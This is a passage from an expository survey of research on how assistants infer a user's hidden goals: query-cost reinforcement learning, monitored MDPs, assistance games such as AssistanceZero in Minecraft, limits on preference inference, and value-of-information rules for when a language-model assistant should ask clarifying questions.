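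To pick a question, they compare the agent's current policy with the adversary's. For each reward, they multiply the gap between its bounds by how often either policy collects it, and ask about the reward with the largest product. Here the Italian place has a gap of 8 and the Thai place a gap of 2, so the guide asks whether the Italian place is worth at least 4, the midpoint of its bounds. Few callers could answer that directly, but if 8 is the best meal on offer and 0 the worst, the guide can ask whether the caller would take the Italian place over a coin toss between those two meals.

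| | Bounds on the Italian place | Maximum regret, Thai | Maximum regret, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0 to 8 | 4 | 6 |
| After a yes | 4 to 8 | 4 | 2 |
| After a no | 0 to 4 | 0 | 6 |

If the answer is yes, the guide switches its recommendation, and the worst case becomes half as bad. If the answer is no, the Thai place is certain to be at least as good as the other restaurant, so the guide can stop asking, even though it still doesn't know what either one is worth.

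The same thing happened on a larger scale in Regan and Boutilier's experiments, which used 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the agent's questions using the true rewards. On average, the agent had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. By then the total width of the bounds was still about 68% of what it had been at the start. A simpler rule, under which the agent always asked about the reward with the widest gap, narrowed the bounds to 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of the questions concerned rewards that didn't affect the choice of policy. Under the better rule, the agent asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

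A second test involved two computer servers that share three units of resource. It had 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. The questions go to a server, which has to run a simulation to answer each one. Two hundred questions might be acceptable for a server, but a person phoning about dinner won't answer even 50.

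Finding the adversary's best reply exactly is too slow for all but small problems, though an approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. The model also assigns no penalty to asking a question. The agent stops asking when its maximum regret falls below a threshold that someone has to choose.

### Why it pays to look early

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) model an agent that chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to see the reward at a query cost c. The agent earns the reward either way, and it aims to maximise total reward minus total query costs.

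Suppose an agent has two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent knows this. The second gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. The agent can find out which only by trying the second option and observing its reward, and observing incurs a penalty. Without observing, the agent expects an average of 0.5 per step from either option. If it observes, it can keep the second option when the reward is 1 and return to the first when the reward is 0, which raises the expected average to 0.75. Observing therefore gains 0.25 per step, so if the penalty is 2, observing is worthwhile only if more than 8 steps remain afterward.

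With 20 steps remaining, the look brings a net gain of 0.25 × 20 − 2 = 3. Each step of delay reduces this gain by 0.25, because the benefit shrinks while the 2 subtracted for looking stays the same. The net gain is 0.5 after a delay of ten steps and negative after more than twelve.

Krueger and colleagues extend this argument to all bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options. An agent that doesn't pay to observe its reward enters the next step with the same information and less time to use it, so if observing wasn't worth the cost before, it isn't worth it now. The best strategy is therefore to pay for a while and then never again. When actions also change the state, the agent may do better to wait, because it can first learn how the world works without paying and then pay to observe rewards where they matter.

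Deciding how long to keep paying is harder when rewards are noisy. Suppose the known option gives a reward of 0.7, and the other gives 1 on either 80% or 20% of steps, with both rates equally likely. If the agent pays to look at the uncertain option's reward once and sees a 1, its estimate for that option rises from 0.5 to 0.68, still below 0.7. Since no single result can change the agent's choice, an agent that values one look at a time assigns the first look a value of zero and never looks. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to about 0.76. This happens 34% of the time, so looking twice gains about 0.022 per step on average, or 22 points over 1,000 steps. The two looks cost 4 points and require two tries of an option that seemed slightly worse.

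Optimistic exploration, the usual remedy for agents that settle too soon, doesn't solve this. An optimistic agent picks whichever action would be best if everything uncertain turned out well. Even then, choosing an option and observing the result is worse by c than choosing the same option without observing it, so the agent never observes a result and never learns.

An exact solution exists in principle. The agent could work backward through every record of successes and failures it might accumulate. But with six options and 10,000 steps, a size Krueger and colleagues used in one of their tests, there are more than 10³⁹ possible records, even if each one lists only how often each option succeeded and failed. They propose a shortcut called the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates m, the number of looks in a row that it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best,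 and pays if

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing now)

The loss covers all remaining steps, and α sets how willing the agent is to pay. In the first example, the two options are tied, so m is 1, and committing now loses 0.25 per step on average. With α = 1, the rule is 2 < 0.25n, where n is the number of steps left, which gives the same threshold of 8.

In the tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better when the price changed. Two of the alternatives sometimes did badly because they ignored the price.

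Paying for feedback also makes learning slower. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent comparing two nearly equal options loses only the small difference between them each time it tries the worse one. Here every comparison costs c, however small the difference. In the worst case, the total loss over n steps grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2), so going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies the loss by about 22 instead of 10.

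Krueger and colleagues also tested problems with several states. In one, a corridor forks at the end, and only the two final states are worth looking at because the agent passes through the rest whatever it does. Similarly, if the restaurant guide has to open every call with its greeting, asking callers to rate the greeting can't improve the policy. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state separately did best in the corridor. In a plain chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, these methods asked too much and did worse than a method that simulated different numbers of looks and picked the best. When each look carried a penalty of 10, never looking did remarkably well in the chain. The tests were small and preliminary, but they show that a rule for deciding when to ask can fail by asking too much as well as too little.

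### Rewards that a monitor can hide

In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward whenever it pays. But a person giving feedback may be away when the agent wants it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. If the water dries before the owner returns, the robot may never hear a complaint, but the spill still counts as a mistake.

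A monitored Markov decision process consists of an environment and a monitor, each with its own states and actions. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or a blank. The monitor also produces its own reward, usually negative, which can penalise the agent for requesting feedback. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, including the environment rewards it never sees. A request for feedback can fail, and the agent may have to do something else first, such as go to a room with a sensor. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which requests always succeed and always carry the same penalty.

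Parisi and colleagues tried several ways for an agent to handle blanks, the steps where it does not see its reward. They used a grid of nine cells with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 10 in some cells, and a penalty of 0.2 for each request to see the reward. An agent that counted a blank as zero crossed the penalty cells without asking, then asked at the goal, where it expected a positive reward. A restaurant guide that scored unrated calls as zero would have the same incentive to request ratings only from callers it expected to please. An agent that learned nothing from blanks ended up asking at every step, because it had learned to act only when it could see its reward.

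The agent succeeded when it used a reward model. For each combination of state and action, it kept a running average of the rewards it had seen, and it used this average whenever the monitor showed a blank. It learned the best policy in all the grids, which included not asking to see the reward. With noisy rewards, learning took up to twice as long as it did for an agent that could always see them.

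The reward model needs data, which brings back the problem with optimism. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right, and the agent starts one step from the small coin. It can't see what a coin is worth unless it first presses a button that turns on monitoring, which reduces its score. Once the agent knows what the coins are worth, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button. But the agent has to press the button during training to learn that the large coin is worth more.

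An optimistic agent starts with high reward estimates for both coins and takes the left one because it is closer. The agent doesn't see the small reward, so its estimate stays high and it takes the left coin again. Normally, seeing the reward would correct the estimate, and the agent would try the other end next. The agent has no reason to press the button, because it knows that pressing it carries a penalty and doesn't change the coins' rewards. Even if each empty cell carried a small, visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the agent would still go left, since that ends the penalties sooner.

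The solution bases exploration on how often the agent has tried each action in each state, instead of on reward estimates. The agent picks the least-tried combination as its next destination. If t is the number of steps so far and N is the count for that combination, the agent goes there whenever log(t) / N is above a set threshold, and otherwise follows its best current policy. Because log(t) grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring falls toward zero. But the agent never stops exploring completely, so the button eventually becomes the least-tried action and the agent presses it. The agent learns how to reach its destinations from a separate signal that records only whether it has arrived, and no monitor can hide that signal.

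In tests on several small worlds, this was the only one of six methods that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs under every monitor. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and another had many experts, only one of whom was available at a time. However, the method needs each reward to be visible in at least some circumstances, and it spreads its effort evenly over everything the agent could try.

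### When some rewards stay hidden for good

Kazemipour and colleagues dropped the requirement that every reward be visible. In their example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never see. The hidden object could be a treasure chest worth more than the gold or another snake, and the agent can't learn which from any amount of experience. They define the best achievable policy as the one that would be optimal if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value, so the agent should take the gold.

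They call this policy minimax-optimal, but their criterion is worst-case reward, not the minimax regret that Regan and Boutilier use. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1 and the hidden branch anything from −0.5 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, the agent takes the gold. Under minimax regret, it takes the hidden branch, because it could lose at most 0.6 compared with the gold, while taking the gold could mean missing out on 0.9. Regan and Boutilier argue that planning for the worst reward makes agents too conservative. If the worst outcome is a snake worth −10, though, the agent takes the gold under both rules.

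A learning algorithm can't tell a reward it hasn't seen yet from one it can never see. Optimism would make it keep pursuing permanently hidden rewards, and pessimism would stop it from looking for those it could find. The 2025 algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent treats any reward it has never seen as the lowest possible and is mildly optimistic about the rest. In an "observe" episode, it gets an artificial bonus for uncovering rewards it hasn't seen. The bonus depends on an upper estimate of the chance that another try will reveal something. After n failed tries this estimate is 1 − e^(−b/n), where b controls the agent's persistence. With b = 5, it is 63% after five failures and about 5% after a hundred. The agent gradually gives up, and observe episodes become rarer as training goes on.

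Kazemipour and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm's policy is within any chosen margin ε of the minimax-optimal one at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

(states × actions × episode length) / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

where γ is the discount factor and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a reward shows up on only one try in twenty, the limit is twenty times higher than if it always did. They also show, for a simpler problem, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ. Across 48 test problems, the algorithm did better than the count-based method in 43 and about equally well in the other five. In one test where rewards appeared only 5% of the time, it learned 30% faster if it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

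The algorithm's pessimism could backfire with telephone callers, who often hang up once they are satisfied. If every caller hung up after a certain quick, helpful reply, the algorithm would assume the lowest possible reward for that reply and learn to avoid it.

All of these methods keep a separate record for every state, which is impossible in a large problem. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, presented at a conference in Montréal in August 2026, replaces the records with neural networks that can generalize to similar states. The test problem, in which a robot waters eight plants on a grid of 100 cells, has more than 10²¹ states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

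In one version, the monitor covers only the left half of the room. The task is then unsolvable by the earlier definition, because no experience could prove that plants on the right need water too. The robot still watered both halves properly. Its reward model was about as accurate on the right as on the left (the ratio between the two errors was 1.004).

The researchers then added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The robot had never seen a cactus under supervision, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants because its reward model applied the rule it had correctly learned for those plants. The error ratio rose above two billion, but it was that large mainly because the errors in the monitored half were so small.

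As a remedy, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their predictions tended to match for familiar plants and differ for new ones. At each update, the most cautious policy drew ten of the models at random and planned for the one that gave the worst result. The ordinary robot had watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often. The cautious robot also watered the familiar plants somewhat more often. Such caution limits the harm from a wrong guess, but it doesn't reveal what a new plant needs, so the robot would water too little if the plant turned out to be thirsty.

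### Where a human user breaks the assumptions

The argument for looking early assumes that a look always costs the same, but a question may bother someone more while they are driving than after they have parked. Suppose, in the two-option example, that 20 steps remain and a look costs 4 now but will cost 1 in four steps. Looking now nets 5 − 4 = 1, while waiting nets 4 − 1 = 3. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a person could set the cost according to the situation. A monitored process can represent this because the monitor's cost can vary with its state.

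However, the agent has to know the penalty for asking, or at least see it when it asks. In Parisi and colleagues' model, the agent may not see the environment's reward, but it always sees the monitor's penalty. When an agent questions a person, only that person knows how annoying the question is, just as only they know the goal. The agent could ask how annoying its questions are, but that question could annoy them too.

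These methods also rely on truthful answers. In Regan and Boutilier's procedure, a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true reward. If the Italian restaurant is worth 7 to the caller, but the caller mistakenly answers no, the guide rules out every value above 4. It then recommends the Thai place with a guaranteed regret of zero, when the true regret is between 1 and 3. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

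Random mistakes do less harm to the running average in a monitored process, because they tend to cancel out, but a consistent bias remains. Suppose again that 70% of callers are satisfied and half of the others say yes out of politeness. The average then settles at 85% success, and more data won't correct it. If a success is worth 20 points, every call of that kind looks 3 points better than it is. A rating scale can also hide how bad an outcome was. Parisi and colleagues describe a monitor that reports any reward below −1 as −1, so a loss of 10 looks the same as a loss of 1. Similarly, a diner might give one star out of five for either a slow waiter or a ruined evening. The 2026 work on neural networks still assumes truthful rewards and lists untruthful ones as a problem for future work.

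Finally, the user's goal has to stay the same. A caller who asks about a cheap meal may hear of a better restaurant and decide to spend more. In the earlier example where looking subtracts 2 from the reward, suppose the uncertain option's value has a 12% chance of being redrawn at each later step. A redraw makes what the agent learned out of date, so the gain of 0.25 per step shrinks by 12% each step. Even over an endless future, the gain adds up to only about 1.8, so the agent should never look. If the chance is 1%, the total is nearly 25 and looking is well worthwhile, but the agent has to look again from time to time, so asking first and then stopping for good no longer works.

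## A Minecraft assistant that infers the goal from what the player does

The agents in these formal models learn about the reward from feedback that they are penalized for requesting or have to wait for. But a person working on a task reveals something about the goal with every step, and an assistant can learn from watching, without asking anything.

Researchers model this situation as an assistance game. A person and an assistant share a reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R, and the person's goal θ. Both know the formula and the initial probability of each possible goal, but only the person sees θ. The assistant gets no separate reward for guessing θ correctly, so a correct guess is useful only if it helps the assistant choose actions that increase the shared reward.

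The idea goes back to a 2007 conference paper, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, expanded into a full theory. They treat the person as part of the environment. A fixed rule π(a | s, θ) gives the probability that someone with goal θ takes action a in state s, and it need not be a sensible rule. Once the assistant has it, helping becomes a planning problem for one agent, in which part of the state (θ) is invisible and each of the person's actions is evidence about it:

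new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × π(a | s, θ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second decision-maker, who can choose an action partly to teach the assistant, as in their paperclip example. They proved that finding the best pair of policies is also a one-agent planning problem, and that the assistant needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best way to help in such problems is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, even if nothing in the environment is random. Their proof relies on contrived tasks in which the person's actions reveal nothing until it's too late, and simple approximations worked well on ordinary tasks. In one experiment, twelve graduate students crossed a grid of rooms to fetch things such as wood or gold while an assistant opened doors ahead of them. Depending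 on its version, the assistant saved them 51% to 55% of the actions they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. However, the experiment had so few goals that an assistant could consider each one in turn.

### Why trial and error taught the assistant to stand still

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The setting is a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The player sees a house plan as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's actions, and the two can't talk.

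The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current blocks into the plan:

reward = d(before, θ) − d(after, θ)

A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. An empty cell that should hold stone is one action away from the plan. If the assistant puts wood there, the cell is two actions away, because someone has to break the wood and then place the stone.

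The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs many episodes and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan. When the plan was hidden, the assistant built 0% of the house, and a simulated player needed 203 place and break actions with the assistant, compared with 200 alone.

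If an assistant places a block that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. An untrained assistant's guesses are almost always below that threshold, and it loses nothing by standing still. So early in training it mainly learns to stop building, and then it has few chances to learn which blocks are right. Laidlaw and colleagues also blame noise. The shared reward includes points that the player earns or loses, a sensible guess sometimes loses a point because the plan is unusual, and an episode can last 1,500 steps.

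They got the assistant to build 7% of the house by rewarding it only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing the correct blocks. They warn that this reward is no longer the right one, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might gain by preventing the player from placing any.

### Separating the guess from the move

The paper's solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero picks each move by tree search, simulating many possible continuations and favouring moves that lead to good ones. This requires the next state and the reward for each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the player does and the reward depends on the player's hidden plan, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network takes in the history of the episode and has four outputs.

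| Output | What it predicts | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The block type in each cell of the plan | The actual plan |
| Player | The player's next action | The action the player took |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Move | Good actions for the assistant | The actions the search preferred |

The search looks ahead by picking a promising action for the assistant, sampling the player's response from the player prediction, and working out which blocks would result. It scores the step with the goal prediction. If an empty cell has a 70% chance of being stone in the plan, 20% of being wood and 10% of staying empty, placing stone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and placing wood scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. When the search reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, it adds the value estimate to the step scores and uses the total to update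 its ratings of the moves that led there.

This avoids PPO's problem because the goal output learns from the plan. It can improve during episodes in which the assistant places nothing, and a run of lost points doesn't stop it from improving. Memory was essential. A version without the network's recurrent layers built about 0% of the house, compared with 25% for the full version in the same test. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

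Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses left out of training, using two simulated players. One imitates recorded human play, and the other combines imitation with planning.

| Simulated player | Assistant | Player's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
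| Imitation with planning | None | 245 | |
| Imitation with planning | Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The player and AssistanceZero together also finished more of the house, 80% instead of 71% with the imitation player.

The assistant trained by imitation mirrors the first stages of training a chatbot. It first learned to predict building moves from 10,000 simulated episodes with the plan removed, then learned to copy a human helper. It is a weak baseline because it had only nine recorded episodes of that helper. The researchers left out a version trained on human ratings because a single action in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, is hard to rate on its own.

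In the human study, sixteen people each built one house five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero (trained on the planning player) and with an experienced human player, in varying orders and without knowing which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points. They needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues say in one place that AssistanceZero is nearly as helpful as the expert and in another that a sizeable gap remains, which is the fairer description.

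### How one broken block corrects a whole wall

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one episode, it built the walls too high. After the player broke one block, the assistant removed the others at that height.

Bayes' rule shows how one block can be enough. The numbers here are invented. The assistant has built a wall five blocks high and is 80% sure that the plan calls for five, with a 20% chance of four. If the plan says four, the player will break a block in the top row on 10% of moves. If it says five, the player will do so only by accident, on 0.5% of moves. The player breaks one. The chance that the wall should be four high rises to

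(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005) = 83%

Removing each of the other blocks in the row is now worth 2 × 0.83 − 1, or about 0.67 points, so the assistant removes them.

The assistant didn't ask a question, and the player corrected it with one action they would have had to take anyway. The correction also came in time to help with the current house, unlike the restaurant guide's question at the end of a call. But this works only if the player notices the mistake. Minecraft players had the plan in front of them, while the caller who forgot the phone number saw nothing to correct.

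The inference also depends on how often the assistant thinks players break blocks by accident. If that happened on 5% of moves instead of 0.5%, the same broken block would raise the chance of a four-block wall to only 33%, and the assistant should leave the row alone.

### Known goals and an assumed player

As is usual in the laboratory, the researchers had their software assign the goals when they trained AssistanceZero, so the software could also supply the correct answers for training the goal output. When the assistant works with a real person, nobody has to compute the reward, but two assumptions from training have to hold.

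One limitation is that every goal was a house. The plans came from a collection of houses that people had made when asked to build any house they liked, and the researchers shrank many of the larger ones to fit. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection. A player who wanted a bridge would be a harder test. The network predicts the plan cell by cell, so it could in principle represent a bridge, but it learned what to predict only from houses.

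The other assumption is the user model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and then compared eight user models. Two assumed that people pursue the reward almost perfectly, a common assumption in this field. These models predicted people's actions very badly and built much too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Assistants trained with them performed worst. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, finishing only 41% in ten minutes, probably because small errors accumulated. Imitation combined with planning predicted actions nearly as well and finished 75%, so the researchers used it for the assistant in the human study.

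That study shows that a user model built from five people can be good enough to help sixteen others. But all sixteen were following a plan that someone had given them. People building for themselves might start with only a vague idea of the house, or change their idea halfway through.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of a person's actions serve their goals and which, like the player's slip, are errors.

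A person can be described by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). A player who puts an oak roof on every house might like oak and build competently, might dislike oak and always act against that taste, or might have no preferences and just make those moves. All three explanations predict the same actions, so further observation can't separate them. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function, and whatever it does, its loss under some of them will be at least half of the largest possible loss.

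When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a few lines to a program that describes a person's true goals and errors can reverse both, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. A few lines can also turn any program that produces the person's behaviour into one that describes someone who has no preferences and just makes those moves. That explanation is therefore always close to the simplest possible.

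A preference for simplicity would favour such an empty explanation only if the sensible explanation is longer, and they only conjecture that it is. Their reasons are plausible. A full account of someone's biases would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and how much for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person can give different answers when the order of the questions changes.

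One reply is that these reasons show only that the sensible explanation is long, not that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might well contain something like goals and biases. The empty explanation would then have to be built from that program, making it slightly longer. The original argument would also seem to count against physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it does less to rule out the reversed goal. Which explanation is shorter by a few lines can depend on the programming language. Choosing the wrong one also matters more here than in physics, because physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for prediction, while an assistant that adopts the reversed goal will work against the person.

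Another reply is that people regularly infer one another's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions, and that designers will have to build some into their systems. Fern and colleagues built in the assumption that users are close to rational. They first estimated the probability of an action as proportional to exp(K × Q), where Q is how well the action serves the goal in the long run and K is how reliably users choose well. The assistant then adjusted this estimate to each user's habits.

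Laidlaw and colleagues also had the plan for each recorded session, so they could count it as an error when a player put wood where the plan showed stone. This avoids the argument, which concerns goals that nobody ever sees, but it assumes that the player wanted what the plan showed. That assumption seems safe for a short game, but it was less safe for the Cambridge guide's paid callers, who often strayed from their task sheets. Asking people what they want also requires assumptions, because an answer is itself behaviour and the assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

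### When the person and the assistant adapt to each other

AssistanceZero learned to help a simulated player whose way of playing never changed, but real people learn what their assistant responds to. Two papers from July 2026 study what happens when the person and the assistant both adapt.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many short rounds. In each round, the person sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The paper compares its algorithms with the fixed pair of policies that would have earned the most over all the rounds. Its fast algorithms for the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that pair's total, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on.

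The 63% reflects how hard it is to choose a good set of responses. If the person has only three possible gestures, the assistant must choose three responses, each of which suits some goals. Picking the three that together suit the most goals is a standard hard problem called maximum coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

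Agreeing on a code beforehand speeds up learning. Without one, the shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the person can use a sequence of actions to announce a new policy, and the assistant knows how to decode it, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2). Making the game 100 times as long then multiplies the shortfall by about 10 instead of about 32.

These guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to meet when the goal is private. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which the restaurant guide did not. The person must also follow an algorithm that rarely changes its policy, so that the assistant can keep up. The goals can vary from round to round, but not in response to earlier play. If an adversary picks them after watching both sides, and the person has two signals for three goals, no learning algorithm can avoid losing an average of at least one-sixth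 of a point per round against the benchmark, where a perfect round earns one point.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) ask what goes wrong when a robot assumes that people act as if they were alone. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top.

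Someone working alone on the wide shape would have to add a block at the side. Someone working alone on the tall shape could start with either block, so would start at the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial belief in the wide shape, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, the new belief is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot is certain they want the tall shape and adds the block at the side. So when b is below one-third, someone who wants the wide shape can't get it.

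The robot can solve this by expecting people to anticipate its reaction. Someone who wants the tall shape does best to start on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. The robot can therefore conclude that a block at the side means the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy in games where giving a clear signal doesn't reduce the person's reward. The paperclip example falls outside this class, because the clearer signal there reduced the reward by 0.04. The proof also applies only in the limit of perfectly rational players. When b is small, the advantage of the clear signal can be tiny, and someone who is only roughly rational may not act on it.

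If people don't adapt, the cleverer robot can do worse. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, 80% want the tall one, and all act as if they were alone. The simpler robot always builds the tall shape and satisfies 80%. The cleverer robot satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape but misreads the half of the tall group who start at the side, so it satisfies only 60% overall. Once people learn how it interprets their actions, it satisfies everyone, while the simpler robot still can't build the wide shape.

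## Language-model assistants that weigh a question against its cost

The Minecraft player and the assistant couldn't talk, so the assistant had to work out the plan from the player's blocks. People can tell a language-model assistant what they want, but they rarely tell it everything. "Book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and how many layovers the user will accept. The assistant can book its best guess or take up some of the user's time by asking first.

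### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists worked out a rule for such choices in the 1960s. Let b be the assistant's belief about the hidden goal θ, and U(θ, a) the payoff from action a if the goal is θ. An assistant that acts now picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is worth

V(b) = max over a of the average of U(θ, a) under b

If it first asks question q and hears answer y, its belief changes to b_y and it chooses again. The value of information is then

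VoI(q) = (average of V(b_y) over the possible answers) − V(b)

The assistant should ask only if VoI(q) is greater than the query cost c.

Suppose a user wants a table at Luigi's, which has one branch in the centre of town and another by the station. The assistant assigns a 70% probability to the user meaning the centre and 30% to the station. The right table is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0, so booking the centre without asking is worth 7 on average. If the assistant asks and the user answers truthfully, it always books the right table, so the answer is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

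People misread questions and reply carelessly, so suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time, whichever branch the user wants. The user then says "centre" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and Bayes' rule gives the assistant's new belief after each answer.

| How often the answer is right | After "centre" | After "station" | Expected payoff | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
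| Always | Centre is certain | Station is certain | 10 | 3 |
| 80% of the time | Centre is 90% likely | Station is 63% likely | 8 | 1 |
| 70% of the time | Centre is 84% likely | The odds are even | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, even the answer "station" only brings the odds to even. No answer gives the assistant a reason to change its booking, so the question isn't worth asking at any cost above zero. When a user answers inattentively, a question can be worthless even if the assistant is quite unsure.

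### Rules that leave out the stakes

Many assistants use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. In the Luigi's example, confidence is 70% whether the booking is for a quick coffee, worth 1, or an anniversary dinner, worth 100. A truthful answer is worth 0.3 for the coffee and 30 for the dinner. If asking reduces the value by 1, the assistant should ask only about the dinner. With a threshold of 80%, it asks about both, and with a threshold of 60%, it asks about neither.

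Other methods choose the question with the largest information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty, measured in bits. Information gain is also the same for the coffee and the dinner, and it can be positive even when the answer is useless. For example, the answer that is right 70% of the time removes about 0.10 bits of uncertainty on average, but the assistant books the same table whatever the answer is.

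*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model estimate each part of the calculation. The model assigns a probability to each possible goal. For each candidate question, which has a fixed set of answers, it predicts how a user with each goal would reply and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible reply. The program then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

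They tried this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a guessing game, the model could earn 1 point by identifying one of 100 animals with yes-or-no questions. In a medical version based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it could earn 10 points by picking the right diagnosis from 15. The third task was to recommend one of three flights after seeing the user's choices in five earlier rounds. The fourth was online shopping from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" for someone who wanted a red Adidas one in medium.

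In two games the paper chose as illustrations, the stakes affected when the program stopped asking questions. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the medical game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and a rule with a 90% threshold would have stopped there with the wrong diagnosis. The estimated value of another question was still 0.70, so the program continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after the thirteenth question. In the animal game, the estimated value of another question fell to 0.05 after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident. The program stopped and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold rule would have continued to question 17 and made the same guess.

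Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the competing methods by hand for each task and cost. That count seems to treat a few narrow losses as matches. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, their method scored 14.14 on the two guessing games, below the 14.40 scored by asking a fixed number of questions.

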